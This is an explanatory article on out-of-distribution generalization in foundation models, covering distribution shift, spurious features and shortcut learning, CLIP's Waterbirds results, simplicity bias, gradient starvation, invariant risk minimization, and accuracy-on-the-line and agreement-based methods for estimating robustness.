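# Out-of-distribution generalization in foundation models and the features they rely on

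## What do "out-of-distribution" and "spurious feature" mean for a foundation model?

A foundation model is a machine-learning model trained once on a broad collection of text, images or both, then adapted or prompted for many tasks. The large language models behind chatbots are foundation models, as is CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI system that matches images with captions. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization means that a model still gives right answers on inputs that differ systematically from its training data, such as sketches when it learned from photographs, or X-rays from a hospital that supplied none of the training scans. Whether it does so depends largely on which properties of the input it uses. For example, a cow on a beach poses no special difficulty for a classifier that distinguishes cows from camels by their shape, but one that relies on green grass versus yellow sand may label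 the cow a camel.

### How distributions shift

Each example pairs an input x, such as a photograph, with its correct label y. The training examples come from a distribution P(x, y), which gives the probability of each pair. The examples in a test or in real use come from a distribution Q(x, y). When Q equals P, the test inputs are in-distribution. Any difference between the two is a distribution shift, and inputs from a shifted Q are out-of-distribution. The shift is often to a new domain, which is a group of inputs with a common source or style (photographs, sketches, one hospital's scans).

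The joint distribution factors in two ways, P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y), and researchers usually classify shifts by which factor changes. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, has an example of each. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule from input to label, P(y | x), does not, as when a classifier of cats and dogs is trained on photographs and then applied to cartoons. In label shift, the proportions of the labels, P(y), change but P(x | y) does not, as when a disease becomes more common but causes the same symptoms. In concept shift, P(y | x) itself changes. For example, Americans in different regions use different names for the same soft drink, so the right label depends on the region.

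The chapter also explains why no method can guarantee robustness to distribution shift in general. If the test images stay the same but their labels are swapped, so that every "cat" is now a "dog", no method could detect the change from the unlabeled images, let alone correct for it. Any claim about OOD generalization therefore needs an assumption about what stays fixed.

Ordinary training assumes that everything does. Its technical name is empirical risk minimization (ERM). A loss function ℓ measures how wrong the model's output is on one example, and training searches for the parameters θ with the smallest average loss over the n training examples:

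minimize over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Q appears nowhere in this expression. Neither does any preference about which parts of x the model should use.

### Core features, spurious features and shortcuts

A feature is a property of the input that a model can represent and use in its output, such as an outline, a texture, a background color or the word "not". In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use a toy experiment to show how several features can fit the same data. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed, because it had learned the objects' positions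 rather than their shapes. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, since the moons were smaller. Shape, the feature most people would have had in mind, fit the training data no better than position or pixel count.

Geirhos and colleagues turn this into a nested classification of decision rules. Only some possible rules get the training examples right. Some of those memorize the examples and fail on new ones from the same distribution. Shortcuts are rules that pass this in-distribution test but fail when the distribution shifts. The standard test, which uses a random portion of the data set aside before training, can therefore expose memorization but not shortcuts.

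On their account, a good OOD test needs a real distribution shift, a well-defined right answer (white noise, for example, has no correct label for a photo classifier to give), and enough difficulty that current models struggle. But if researchers choose tests because models fail them, the failure rate on those tests is a poor estimate of how often models fail in ordinary use.

A core feature determines the right answer in every setting where the task arises, such as the bird in a bird photograph. A spurious feature correlates with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses spurious features and works only while their correlation with the answer holds. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes spurious correlations, which are properties of a dataset and a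 task, from shortcuts, which exist only once a model relies on those correlations. A model trained on data full of spurious correlations can therefore still ignore them.

Steinmann and colleagues also distinguish correlations by origin. Waterbirds spend more time on water than landbirds do, so even a perfect sample of the world's bird photographs would contain a correlation between waterbirds and water backgrounds. If one photographer took all the waterbird pictures and signed them, the signature would correlate with the label only because of how someone collected the data, and better sampling would remove that correlation.

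### How CLIP and vision-language models work

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each with the text that accompanied it. CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into a vector of the same length. A training step takes a batch of N pairs (N was 32,768) and computes the similarity s(i, j) between every image i and every text j, where similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Of the N² combinations only N are real pairs. The loss for image i is

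−log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ]

where τ is a scale that the model learns along the way. The same formula applies to each text against all the images, and training minimizes the average of the two. The loss falls as each image moves closer to its own caption and away from the other 32,767. CLIP never has to write a caption, only to pick the right one out. In the developers' trials this was about four times as efficient as a similar model that predicted the words of the caption.

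Image-text encoders map images and captions into one space. They can be used zero-shot, meaning on a task for which they were given no training examples. To sort photographs into dogs and cats, a user writes a short description of each class, runs the descriptions through the text encoder and each photograph through the image encoder, and picks the class whose vector is closest to the photograph's. With this method, CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. CLIP used none of the 1.28 million labeled examples that ResNet-50 was trained on.

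A vision-language model (VLM) answers questions about images by generating text. It usually consists of an image encoder, often one from a CLIP-style model, connected to a language model. The encoder cuts the image into patches and produces a vector for each. A small network converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for input words. The language model processes them along with the user's question and generates an answer one word-piece at a time. Developers train the combined model on captioned images and then on questions with answers. The model's answers can therefore draw on both the patch vectors and what the language model learned from text about how the world usually looks. Many papers also call CLIP itself a vision-language model, although it generates no text.

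Researchers often adapt a pretrained model by fine-tuning it or by training a linear probe. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller dataset for a specific task and changes the model's parameters. A linear probe leaves the model unchanged. The researcher records the vectors the model produces at some layer for each input and trains a linear classifier (a weighted sum of the vector's entries with a threshold) on those vectors alone. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain the information needed for the task in a simple form, but not that the model uses that information to produce its own outputs.

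### The Waterbirds example

The best-known test for spurious features in images comes from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, either ocean and lakes or bamboo and broadleaf forest. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird (such as a gull, pelican or mallard) or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of each class appears on its usual background and 5% on the other. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, half of each class is on water and half on land, which gives enough images of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them.

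Combining class and background gives four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. When Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with ERM, it classified every training image correctly. On the test set, its average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training set, was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%.

Unlike that model, OpenAI's CLIP was not trained on the skewed data, but *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues, 2022) found that CLIP's zero-shot accuracy also varies with the background. The table shows the paper's figures for each group, alongside that group's share of a hypothetical dataset with equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, where 95% of the birds are on their usual background.

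| Bird | Background | Share of images | CLIP accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbird | Water | 47.5% | 88.3% |
| Waterbird | Land | 2.5% | 70.1% |
| Landbird | Land | 47.5% | 99.1% |
| Landbird | Water | 2.5% | 90.5% |

The average accuracy on this collection is 0.475 × 88.3 + 0.025 × 70.1 + 0.475 × 99.1 + 0.025 × 90.5, or about 93%. The worst-group accuracy is 70.1%, for waterbirds on land, but this group barely affects the average because it makes up only one image in forty. The same model's average accuracy drops to 87% when each class is split evenly between water and land backgrounds, and to about 81% when 95% of the birds are on the unusual background for their class.

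This is a covariate shift as defined earlier, because the mix of images changes but a gull is a waterbird wherever it stands. However, a picture with water shows a waterbird 95% of the time in the original collection and 50% of the time in the evenly split one. A rule that uses only the background therefore faces a concept shift, even though the relation between bird and label stays the same for a rule that uses only the bird. This is the basic reason that a model's generalization depends on which features it uses.

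The CLIP figures are an illustration from 2022 and don't show how the best current models perform. Ranasinghe and colleagues also used an unusual procedure to get them. They compared prompts made from lists of species names with each location in the image, and they report that results vary substantially with the choice of prompts. A CLIP-style model that they trained on only 12 million pairs did far worse, scoring 80.2% on waterbirds over water against 48.1% over land, and 71.7% on landbirds over land against 38.8% over water. Background doesn't fully explain even the results for OpenAI's CLIP. That model did slightly better on landbirds over water than on waterbirds over water, so part of its low worst-group score reflects the fact that it finds waterbirds harder to classify anyway.

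### Spurious for which task?

Calling the water "spurious" assumes that the task is to classify the bird. Steinmann and colleagues point out that if the task were to sort the same pictures by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one.

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it isn't causal, a definition that doesn't seem to depend on what the model is for. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found that very few of a first round of 65 machine-learning papers relied on this definition. Researchers instead judged a correlation by whether it was relevant to the task, whether it would hold on new data, whether a human would use it, or whether using it would do harm. These criteria can conflict with the causal definition and with each other. The height of the tides correlates with the brightness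 of the night because the moon drives both. This correlation is non-causal but stable, and a model could predict tides from it reasonably well. Similarly, a medical model may use a feature that doctors miss, which fails the test of whether a human would use it but may be exactly what a hospital wants.

Of the four criteria, stability on new data fits OOD generalization best, and the definition of a core feature above uses it. Someone still has to judge what the task is and where it will arise. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

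The difficulty is greater for a foundation model than for a bird classifier, because a foundation model has no single task. CLIP is trained to match pictures to captions, and water in a picture is good evidence for a caption such as "gulls over the harbor". The same feature is spurious when a user asks which kind of bird is in the picture. Removing all background information from the model would fix this problem in bird identification but make the model worse at matching captions.

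### What counts as unseen?

The definitions so far assume that somebody knows P. That is roughly true for a classifier trained on ImageNet, since anyone can look through the photographs and check what is missing, but it isn't true for CLIP. Radford and colleagues gathered its 400 million training pairs with 500,000 search queries, starting from every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, and took up to 20,000 pairs per query. They released the model but not the data, so a researcher who tests CLIP on sketches of birds cannot tell how many such sketches were in its training data. If there were many, a high score reflects domain contamination, which means that the training data contained other examples from the supposedly unseen domain. Such doubts are one reason researchers also compare models by effective robustness, which is how much more accurate a model is on shifted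 data than its in-distribution accuracy would predict.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, argue that out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization is a different kind of problem for foundation models. A language model is pretrained on a huge body of text, then fine-tuned on instructions with example answers, then trained further on people's preferences between outputs. Each stage has its own distribution, so they define an input as OOD with respect to a particular stage when it is improbable under that stage's data, for example when its probability falls below some threshold. A coding request in an odd format may be probable under the pretraining data but improbable under the instruction data. If the model then fails, it fails because it didn't follow the instruction, not because it lacked knowledge,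 and this requires a different fix. They add that several shifts can occur at once, that no one can list all of them in advance, and that a generative model often gives a fluent wrong answer with no sign that it has failed.

This refinement is useful. The paper argues more broadly that adjusting the model cannot be enough, because some questions need facts that postdate the training data, and others need exact computation, such as multiplying very long numbers, that the model can't do with any practical setting of its parameters. Wang and colleagues call this limit the parameter coverage ceiling. They propose an agent that diagnoses how an input is unusual, chooses a response, acts, and checks the result before answering. It can retrieve a document, run a tool, split the problem, adapt the model, abstain, or ask a human.

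Wang and colleagues run no experiments to test this. They support it with definitions, other people's results on retrieval and tool use, and what they call an argument sketch, although they claim a proof in the abstract. They describe their formal statement that agents reach further than models alone as "tautological by design". It says that more inputs become solvable if *some* sequence of retrievals and tool calls would solve them. Whether a given agent will pick that sequence is an empirical question, and they grant that retrieval can return wrong documents and that errors can compound over several steps. They also concede that agents do not replace work on training, and withdraw their earlier claim that agents do.

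In their strongest cases, the model lacks something it needs. By contrast, when a model misclassifies a photograph of a gull in a bamboo forest, the photograph contains everything needed for the right answer, but the model gives weight to the wrong part of it. An agent could help here only if its diagnostic step detected that the input was one the model handles badly. Wang and colleagues put building such diagnostics first on their list of open research problems.

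## Why does a model learn a misleading feature when a better one is available?

Sometimes a spurious feature helps on the training data. If a blurred photograph leaves a bird's species in doubt, the water behind it is useful evidence, and any method that minimizes the average training loss will use it. It is more puzzling when a model relies on a spurious feature even though the core feature would have been enough. In Waterbirds, the bird determines the label in every picture, yet the classifier that Sagawa and colleagues trained still misclassified 40% of the images in the group where it did worst.

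### Simplicity bias

Neural networks trained in the usual way tend to settle on simple rules, which is known as simplicity bias. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made this idea precise enough to test by measuring a feature's complexity as the number of straight pieces in the simplest decision boundary that gets the best accuracy the feature allows. A feature that is positive for one class and negative for the other needs one piece, while a feature whose classes alternate in five bands along a line needs four.

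In one dataset, each image has a handwritten digit on top and a vehicle below. A zero always appears with a car and a one with a truck, so either half is enough to classify the image. Four standard image networks used only the digit. Replacing the vehicles with random ones did not change their outputs, although one of the four, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy at telling the vehicles apart without the digits.

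A second dataset had one simple feature that could give at most 95% accuracy, and many five- or seven-band features that each predicted the label perfectly. Networks trained without the simple feature learned the others and scored 100%, but those trained with it scored about 95%, and scrambling that feature reduced their accuracy to chance. So the bias toward simple features can reduce accuracy even in-distribution. Averaging several networks didn't fix this, and neither did adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it.

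Shah and colleagues designed these features to differ in simplicity. They hypothesize that the spurious features in natural data are usually the simple ones, but their experiments don't test this.

### A two-feature example

Simplicity can't be the whole explanation, because a model can learn the misleading feature even when both features are equally simple. One example is logistic regression with two inputs and a label y that is either +1 or −1. The core feature equals y. The spurious feature equals 3y in 95% of the examples and −3y in the other 5%, the exceptions. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analyze this design with a general size B in place of 3.

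The model computes w₁ × core + w₂ × spurious and predicts the sign of the result. Multiplying that result by y gives the margin m, which is positive when the prediction is right:

typical example: m = w₁ + 3w₂

exception: m = w₁ − 3w₂

The loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−m)). At each step of gradient descent, every example pushes the weights toward a larger margin for itself, with a strength of 1/(1 + e^m). This is ½ when the weights are zero, close to 0 for an example that the model already gets right with confidence, and close to 1 for one that it gets confidently wrong. The learning rate r scales the step. Starting from zero weights, the first step gives

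w₁ = r × ½ × 1 = 0.5r

w₂ = r × ½ × (0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 3) = 1.35r

The spurious weight is now larger than the core weight, even though the core feature is never wrong. A typical example has a margin of 4.55r. An exception has a margin of 0.5r − 4.05r = −3.55r, so the model misclassifies it.

Further training fixes this. With r = 1, each typical example now pushes with a strength of only 0.01, against 0.97 for each exception, so the exceptions supply 83% of the total push despite being 5% of the data. They raise w₁ and lower w₂, but the model doesn't classify them correctly until about the 23rd step. If only one example in 200 were an exception, this would take hundreds of steps.

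Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that if some set of weights classifies every training example correctly, such training makes the weights converge in direction to the maximum-margin solution, the smallest set of weights that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Here the margin constraints are w₁ + 3w₂ ≥ 1 and w₁ − 3w₂ ≥ 1, so the smallest solution is (1, 0), which uses only the core feature. However, convergence is very slow and continues long after the training loss is tiny.

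If the training data has no counterexamples, the second condition disappears and the solution becomes (0.1, 0.3). The spurious feature then contributes nine tenths of a typical example's margin. If the correlation reverses, every margin is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 and every prediction is wrong. More training can't help, because every example pushes the weights in the same direction, (1, 3), throughout training. A few counterexamples therefore determine which rule the model ends up with, but the rarer they are, the longer the model has to train before they have this effect.

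When a model has many inputs, it can rely on a shortcut even if another feature predicts the label perfectly, and long training may not fix this. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with a perfect core feature, a shortcut ten times its size that was right 90% of the time, and 298 inputs of pure noise. The model fit every training example but got less than 40% right on test data where the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time, and it was still below chance after 50,000 passes through the training data. The model can use the noise to memorize the hundred or so training examples where the shortcut is wrong. This takes smaller weights than relying on the core feature, so the maximum-margin solution uses the shortcut and memorizes the exceptions. Nagarajan and colleagues found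 a similar effect with images of real digits. The more often an added spurious feature agreed with the label in training, the worse a maximum-margin classifier did when the correlation flipped.

Puli and colleagues conclude that large margins are the wrong goal when the core feature perfectly predicts the label, and they propose losses that push all margins toward the same value. In the two-feature example, the margins w₁ + 3w₂ and w₁ − 3w₂ are equal only if w₂ is zero.

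### Gradient starvation

The fall in the typical examples' push from 0.5 to 0.01 is an instance of gradient starvation (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020, *Gradient Starvation*). These examples also contain the core feature, so the model could have learned it from them. But once the model gets them right using another feature, they contribute almost nothing to the gradient, and the slower core feature stops improving.

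Their formal definition compares finished models. Let sᵢ be the strength of feature i in the training data, and zⱼ the trained model's response to feature j. Feature i starves feature j if

dzⱼ / d(sᵢ²) < 0

so that making i stronger leaves the model less responsive to j. They prove that this happens when two features of unequal strength overlap slightly in the examples where they occur, for a simplified network that is linear in its parameters.

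A slight change in the training data can make a network ignore a feature it would otherwise use. In one small experiment, a 500-unit network trained on two interlocking crescents of points learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the crescents were shifted slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, other optimizers and the standard forms of regularization made no difference.

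As a remedy, Pezeshki and colleagues proposed spectral decoupling, which penalizes large outputs instead of large weights. They tested it on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where the task was to tell blond from dark hair and blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images. The penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2% but lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. To get this result, they tuned four penalty settings, two for each class.

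CLIP's training loss has the same form as the one in these studies. If the water in a photograph is enough to pick its caption out of the batch, the example teaches the model little about the bird. This is an inference from the formula, and CLIP's very large batch makes water less likely to be enough, since many other captions may also mention it.

### Predictive features and available features

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties that affect how fast a model learns a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data, and availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input. In the two-feature example, the core feature is more predictive, but the spurious one is more available because it is three times as large.

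One study used data generated from two hidden features and independently varied each feature's size and how well it predicted the class. To measure shortcut bias, it compared each network's reliance on the less predictive feature, the shortcut, with that of a statistically optimal classifier, since some reliance can be justified when the features are correlated. The more predictive feature was right 90% of the time. When the shortcut was right only 85% of the time but was 64 times as large, the networks still relied on it too much, and deeper networks did so more. For wide two-layer ReLU networks, an approximate derivation shows that the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of size and class separation, where separation grows with predictivity.

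They also found linear models nearly unbiased. This result differs from the worked example because their core feature was imperfect, so the classes overlapped. Logistic regression then has a single best solution, and enlarging a feature only shrinks its weight to match. When some rule fits the training data perfectly, many solutions do, and the size of a feature affects which one training reaches.

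In images, a feature can be more available because it covers more area. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square, and each shape's color indicated the label. A ResNet-18 relied more on the larger shape even when it was the less reliable one. On Waterbirds, shrinking the background, blanking out patches of it or removing its color made the network better at classifying birds on the unusual background. This is fairly direct evidence that classifiers rely on backgrounds partly because backgrounds fill so much of the picture.

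A feature's availability is harder to separate from its correlation with the label outside such controlled data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rises with this correlation. On Waterbirds, where several shortcuts overlap, the measure did not detect one that the network learned late.

### What happens to the core feature later

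Shah and colleagues' networks never learned the harder feature, but in their digit-and-vehicle data the easy one always matched the label. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) studied what happens when the easy feature is sometimes wrong. Their inputs are strings of +1s and −1s, and each feature is a parity: whether the number of −1s among certain positions is odd or even. Parities get much harder to learn as the number of positions grows. In a typical run, the core feature used ten positions and the spurious one four, and the two agreed in 90% of examples (λ = 0.9). They trained a two-layer network on fresh examples at every step, so it couldn't memorize them.

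The network learned the spurious parity first, then learned the core one more slowly than it would have without the spurious one. Their explanation extends the arithmetic above. Once the network has learned the spurious feature as well as possible, its confidence matches the true rate λ, so typical examples push with strength 1 − λ and exceptions with strength λ. The average is λ(1 − λ) + (1 − λ)λ = 2λ(1 − λ), compared with ½ for a network that has learned nothing. The gradient for the core feature is therefore multiplied by 4λ(1 − λ), which is 0.36 when λ is 0.9 and 0.04 when λ is 0.99.

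Even at 0.99, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly, but this required an unlimited supply of new examples. With a fixed dataset, the delay reduced final accuracy. Simpler spurious features delayed learning more, but even one nearly as complex as the core feature slowed it.

Separate groups of neurons computed the two parities. When λ was high, the spurious group kept its weights long after the network had learned the core feature, because some weight on the spurious feature still lowers the training loss as long as the network is not fully certain of the core one. The spurious feature faded only when the correlation was weak, around 0.6. Because separate neurons compute the two features, retraining only the last layer, a method discussed later, can help.

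Qiu and colleagues also tested methods that train a model briefly and use its mistakes to identify the exceptions. These methods worked when the spurious feature was much simpler than the core one. When the network learned both features gradually and at the same time, the methods didn't identify the exceptions well enough to improve worst-group accuracy.

### Larger learning rates

In the two-feature example, the exceptions supply 83% of the push after a first step with r = 1, but only 7% after one with r = 0.1. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that the learning rate has a large effect in real networks too. In most of their experiments, they trained the model until it classified every training image correctly, then tested it on data without the spurious correlation. The table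 gives the lowest and highest accuracy across the learning rates they tried, with worst-group accuracy for CelebA.

| Dataset (core / spurious feature) | Model | Lowest | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colored MNIST (digit / its color) | Small fully connected network | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Colored MNIST | ResNet-18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Colored MNIST | ResNet-50 | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| Double MNIST (left digit / brighter right digit) | ResNet-50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
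| MNIST-CIFAR (object / digit) | ResNet-18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| CelebA | Swin Transformer, pretrained on ImageNet | 40.9% | 48.2% |

Exceptions made up 2.5% of the training images in Colored MNIST and Double MNIST, and 10% in MNIST-CIFAR. Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate, up to the point where training became unstable.

Barsbey and colleagues suggest that large steps quickly inflate the network's outputs while it still relies on the spurious feature. If all outputs grow by a factor k, the loss on an exception grows in proportion to k, while the loss on a typical example shrinks exponentially. The exceptions then dominate the gradient and break the network's reliance on the shortcut. With small steps, the network can keep the shortcut and memorize the exceptions, as in Puli and colleagues' linear model. As evidence, Barsbey and colleagues show that final accuracy correlated closely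 with the peak share of the loss that came from exceptions during training, though they say they don't have a complete account. All the large gains in the table came from networks trained from scratch on artificially constructed images. The pretrained model, which is closest to a foundation model, gained seven points and still got most of its worst group wrong.

### When the extra features help

Everything so far assumes that the core feature is sufficient and that a good model should ignore the rest. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) turns this assumption into a training method. It needs data from several environments, such as different hospitals, and looks for a representation φ of the input and a classifier f that solve

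minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(f ∘ φ), subject to f being the best classifier on top of φ in every environment e

where Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e. A two-class version of Colored MNIST shows the idea. Color agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, so the best color-based classifier should be more confident in the first than in the second. No single one is optimal in both. Digit shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in each, so a classifier based on shape passes. When the correlation with color reversed at test time, Pezeshki and colleagues measured 23.7% accuracy for ERM and 67.1% for IRM. Their own penalty reached 68.4% without using the environment labels, although they tuned all the methods on the test environment.

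*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) shows theoretically that when some inputs are effects of the label, empirical risk minimization (ERM) can settle on a biased solution that invariant risk minimization (IRM) avoids. If only the mix of inputs changes, both methods converge to the same solution.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) argues that real data often break the assumption behind IRM because of hidden confounders, which are unrecorded variables that influence both the inputs and the label. For example, a state's economic policies may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. If the hidden variable differs between environments, so does the relation between the recorded inputs and the label, and a sufficient invariant feature may not exist.

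In one simulation, the outcome rose with the input within every environment but fell with it in the pooled data, an instance of Simpson's paradox. A linear regression on the pooled data learned the wrong direction, and so did IRM and two other methods designed for distribution shift. Adding summary statistics of each environment's inputs recovered the right direction. Adding a variable influenced by the hidden confounder improved predictions further. That variable is spurious by the causal definition because it has no effect on the outcome, but it helps because it carries information about the confounder, which is missing from the data.

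On real tabular data, such as records of income, hospital readmission and diabetes, ordinary training did better than the specialized methods. XGBoost, a widely used decision-tree method, averaged 77.0% out of distribution, and a small neural network averaged 73.3%. Group DRO, which minimizes the loss on the worst group, reached 72.3%, and IRM reached 64.9%. XGBoost scored 69.9% when given only the inputs that are clearly causes of the outcome.

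These numbers support a narrower claim than the paper's. Most of XGBoost's gain came from adding arguably causal inputs, which brought its accuracy to 76.7%. Adding the remaining, non-causal inputs raised it by only 0.3 points and slightly lowered the neural network's accuracy. The averages also come from randomly chosen settings, and IRM did badly even in-distribution (71.2% against XGBoost's 85.2%), so poor training may explain part of IRM's deficit.

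The theoretical argument is also weaker than it looks, because its proof requires a condition that hidden confounding generally violates. Reddy and colleagues derive a formula in which a model's predictive information depends on how informative its features are within each environment, with no term for invariance. The proof combines two inequalities. By the chain rule for mutual information, both can hold only if the features are exactly as informative about the label when the environment is known as when it is unknown.

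A photograph of a gull contains what a model needs to classify the bird, so relying on the background can only add risk. But a household's record may leave out some of the factors that determine whether it receives food stamps, and a model that discards every non-causal input may lose its only evidence about those missing factors.

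## What does accuracy on shifted data reveal about a model?

The usual test of OOD generalization measures a model's accuracy on in-distribution data and on shifted data. A single pair of scores is hard to interpret. If a classifier gets 76% on the first test and 51% on the second, it may be using a shortcut, or the shifted images may be harder. Researchers therefore run many models on the same two tests and plot one accuracy against the other.

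### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared accuracy in-distribution and on shifted data for more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor classifiers and random forests to the large neural networks of the time. When the two accuracies were plotted against each other, the models fell close to a single line on most of the shifts. Existing theory didn't predict this, because it only limited how far a model's two accuracies could differ. Models with the same in-distribution accuracy could still have had very different accuracies on shifted data.

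The lines are straight only after accuracy is rescaled. A gain from 98% to 99% halves the errors, while a gain from 50% to 51% removes only 2% of them. Miller and colleagues therefore applied the probit function, which stretches both ends of the accuracy scale to infinity. The logit, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is accuracy, has almost the same effect. R² is the share of the variation in rescaled OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

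| Training data | Shifted test data | R² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | CIFAR-10.2, a later re-creation of the dataset | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The test images with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a later re-creation | 0.996 |
| fMoW (satellite images, 2002–2013) | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| iWildCam (animals in camera-trap photographs) | Cameras at new locations | 0.881 for pretrained models, 0.536 for others |

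Changing a network's size, training it longer or giving it more data from the same distribution moved it along the same line relating accuracy on the original distribution to accuracy on shifted data. On iWildCam, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from those trained from scratch.

The correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was weak on Camelyon17, where models detect tumors in tissue slides and the test slides come from a new hospital. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new slides. Strong data augmentation narrowed this spread but did not remove it, and ImageNet pretraining did not strengthen the correlation. Miller and colleagues also found a weak correlation on CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise and on a version of iWildCam with a different split between training and test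 data.

Even a tight line doesn't show that the models ignore spurious features. If they all relied on backgrounds to a similar degree, they would lose accuracy in a regular way and still form a line.

### Effective robustness

Where there is a clear line, researchers can ask whether a new model beats it. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, define the effective robustness of a model f as

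ρ(f) = OOD accuracy of f − β(in-distribution accuracy of f)

where β gives the OOD accuracy that the baseline models' trend predicts. Suppose, to take an invented example, that the baseline line is

logit(OOD) = 0.9 × logit(ID) − 1.0

For a model at 76% in-distribution accuracy, logit(ID) is log(0.76/0.24) = 1.15, so the expected logit(OOD) is about 0.04, or 51% accuracy. The classifier that dropped from 76% to 51% therefore did as well as expected, and its effective robustness is zero. A classifier with the same in-distribution accuracy that reached 70% on the shifted data would have an effective robustness of 19 percentage points.

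*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) fits a baseline to models trained on ImageNet, relating their ImageNet accuracy to their average accuracy on several shifted versions of the benchmark. On a logit scale, the baseline is a line with slope 0.76 and intercept −1.49, so a model with 76% accuracy on ImageNet is expected to reach 35% on the shifted sets. CLIP loses much less accuracy than earlier models.

A change to the training method can raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy on both tests. Suppose it takes the model in the invented example from 76% on the original test and 51% on the shifted test to 60% and 45%. The line predicts 35% on the shifted test for a model at 60% on the original, so effective robustness rises from zero to 10 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in OOD accuracy that an intervention causes, which here is −6 points. They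 found no models with large values of both.

According to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), changing only the size of the training set leaves effective robustness unchanged on common natural shifts of ImageNet. Effective robustness can thus distinguish a model that is better at the task overall from one that copes better with the shift. It can't identify why the second model copes better, which may be because of better features or domain contamination.

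### Estimating OOD accuracy without labels

Plotting these lines requires labels for the shifted data, which are often expensive. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way around this for neural networks. The agreement of two models is the share of inputs on which they give the same answer, right or wrong:

Agr(h, h′) = average over x of 1[h(x) = h′(x)]

where the bracket counts as 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. Baek and colleagues computed agreement for many pairs of networks on both datasets and plotted one against the other on the probit scale. When accuracy followed a line, agreement did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. A researcher can therefore fit the line to agreement, which needs no labels, and use it to convert in-distribution accuracy into an estimate of OOD accuracy.

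On the satellite images, for example, the agreement line had a slope of 0.954 and an intercept of −0.121, while the accuracy line had a slope of 0.952 and an intercept of −0.163. For a model with 76% accuracy in-distribution, the agreement line gives 71% on the shifted data and the accuracy line gives 69%. On the datasets where agreement followed a line, the full method's estimates were within 2 percentage points of the true accuracy on average. On Camelyon17, R² was only 0.23 for agreement and 0.26 for accuracy, so a user could have seen from the agreement plot that the estimate should not be trusted. In *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, Saxena, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that the two lines also matched for question-answering models fine-tuned from different pretrained language models.

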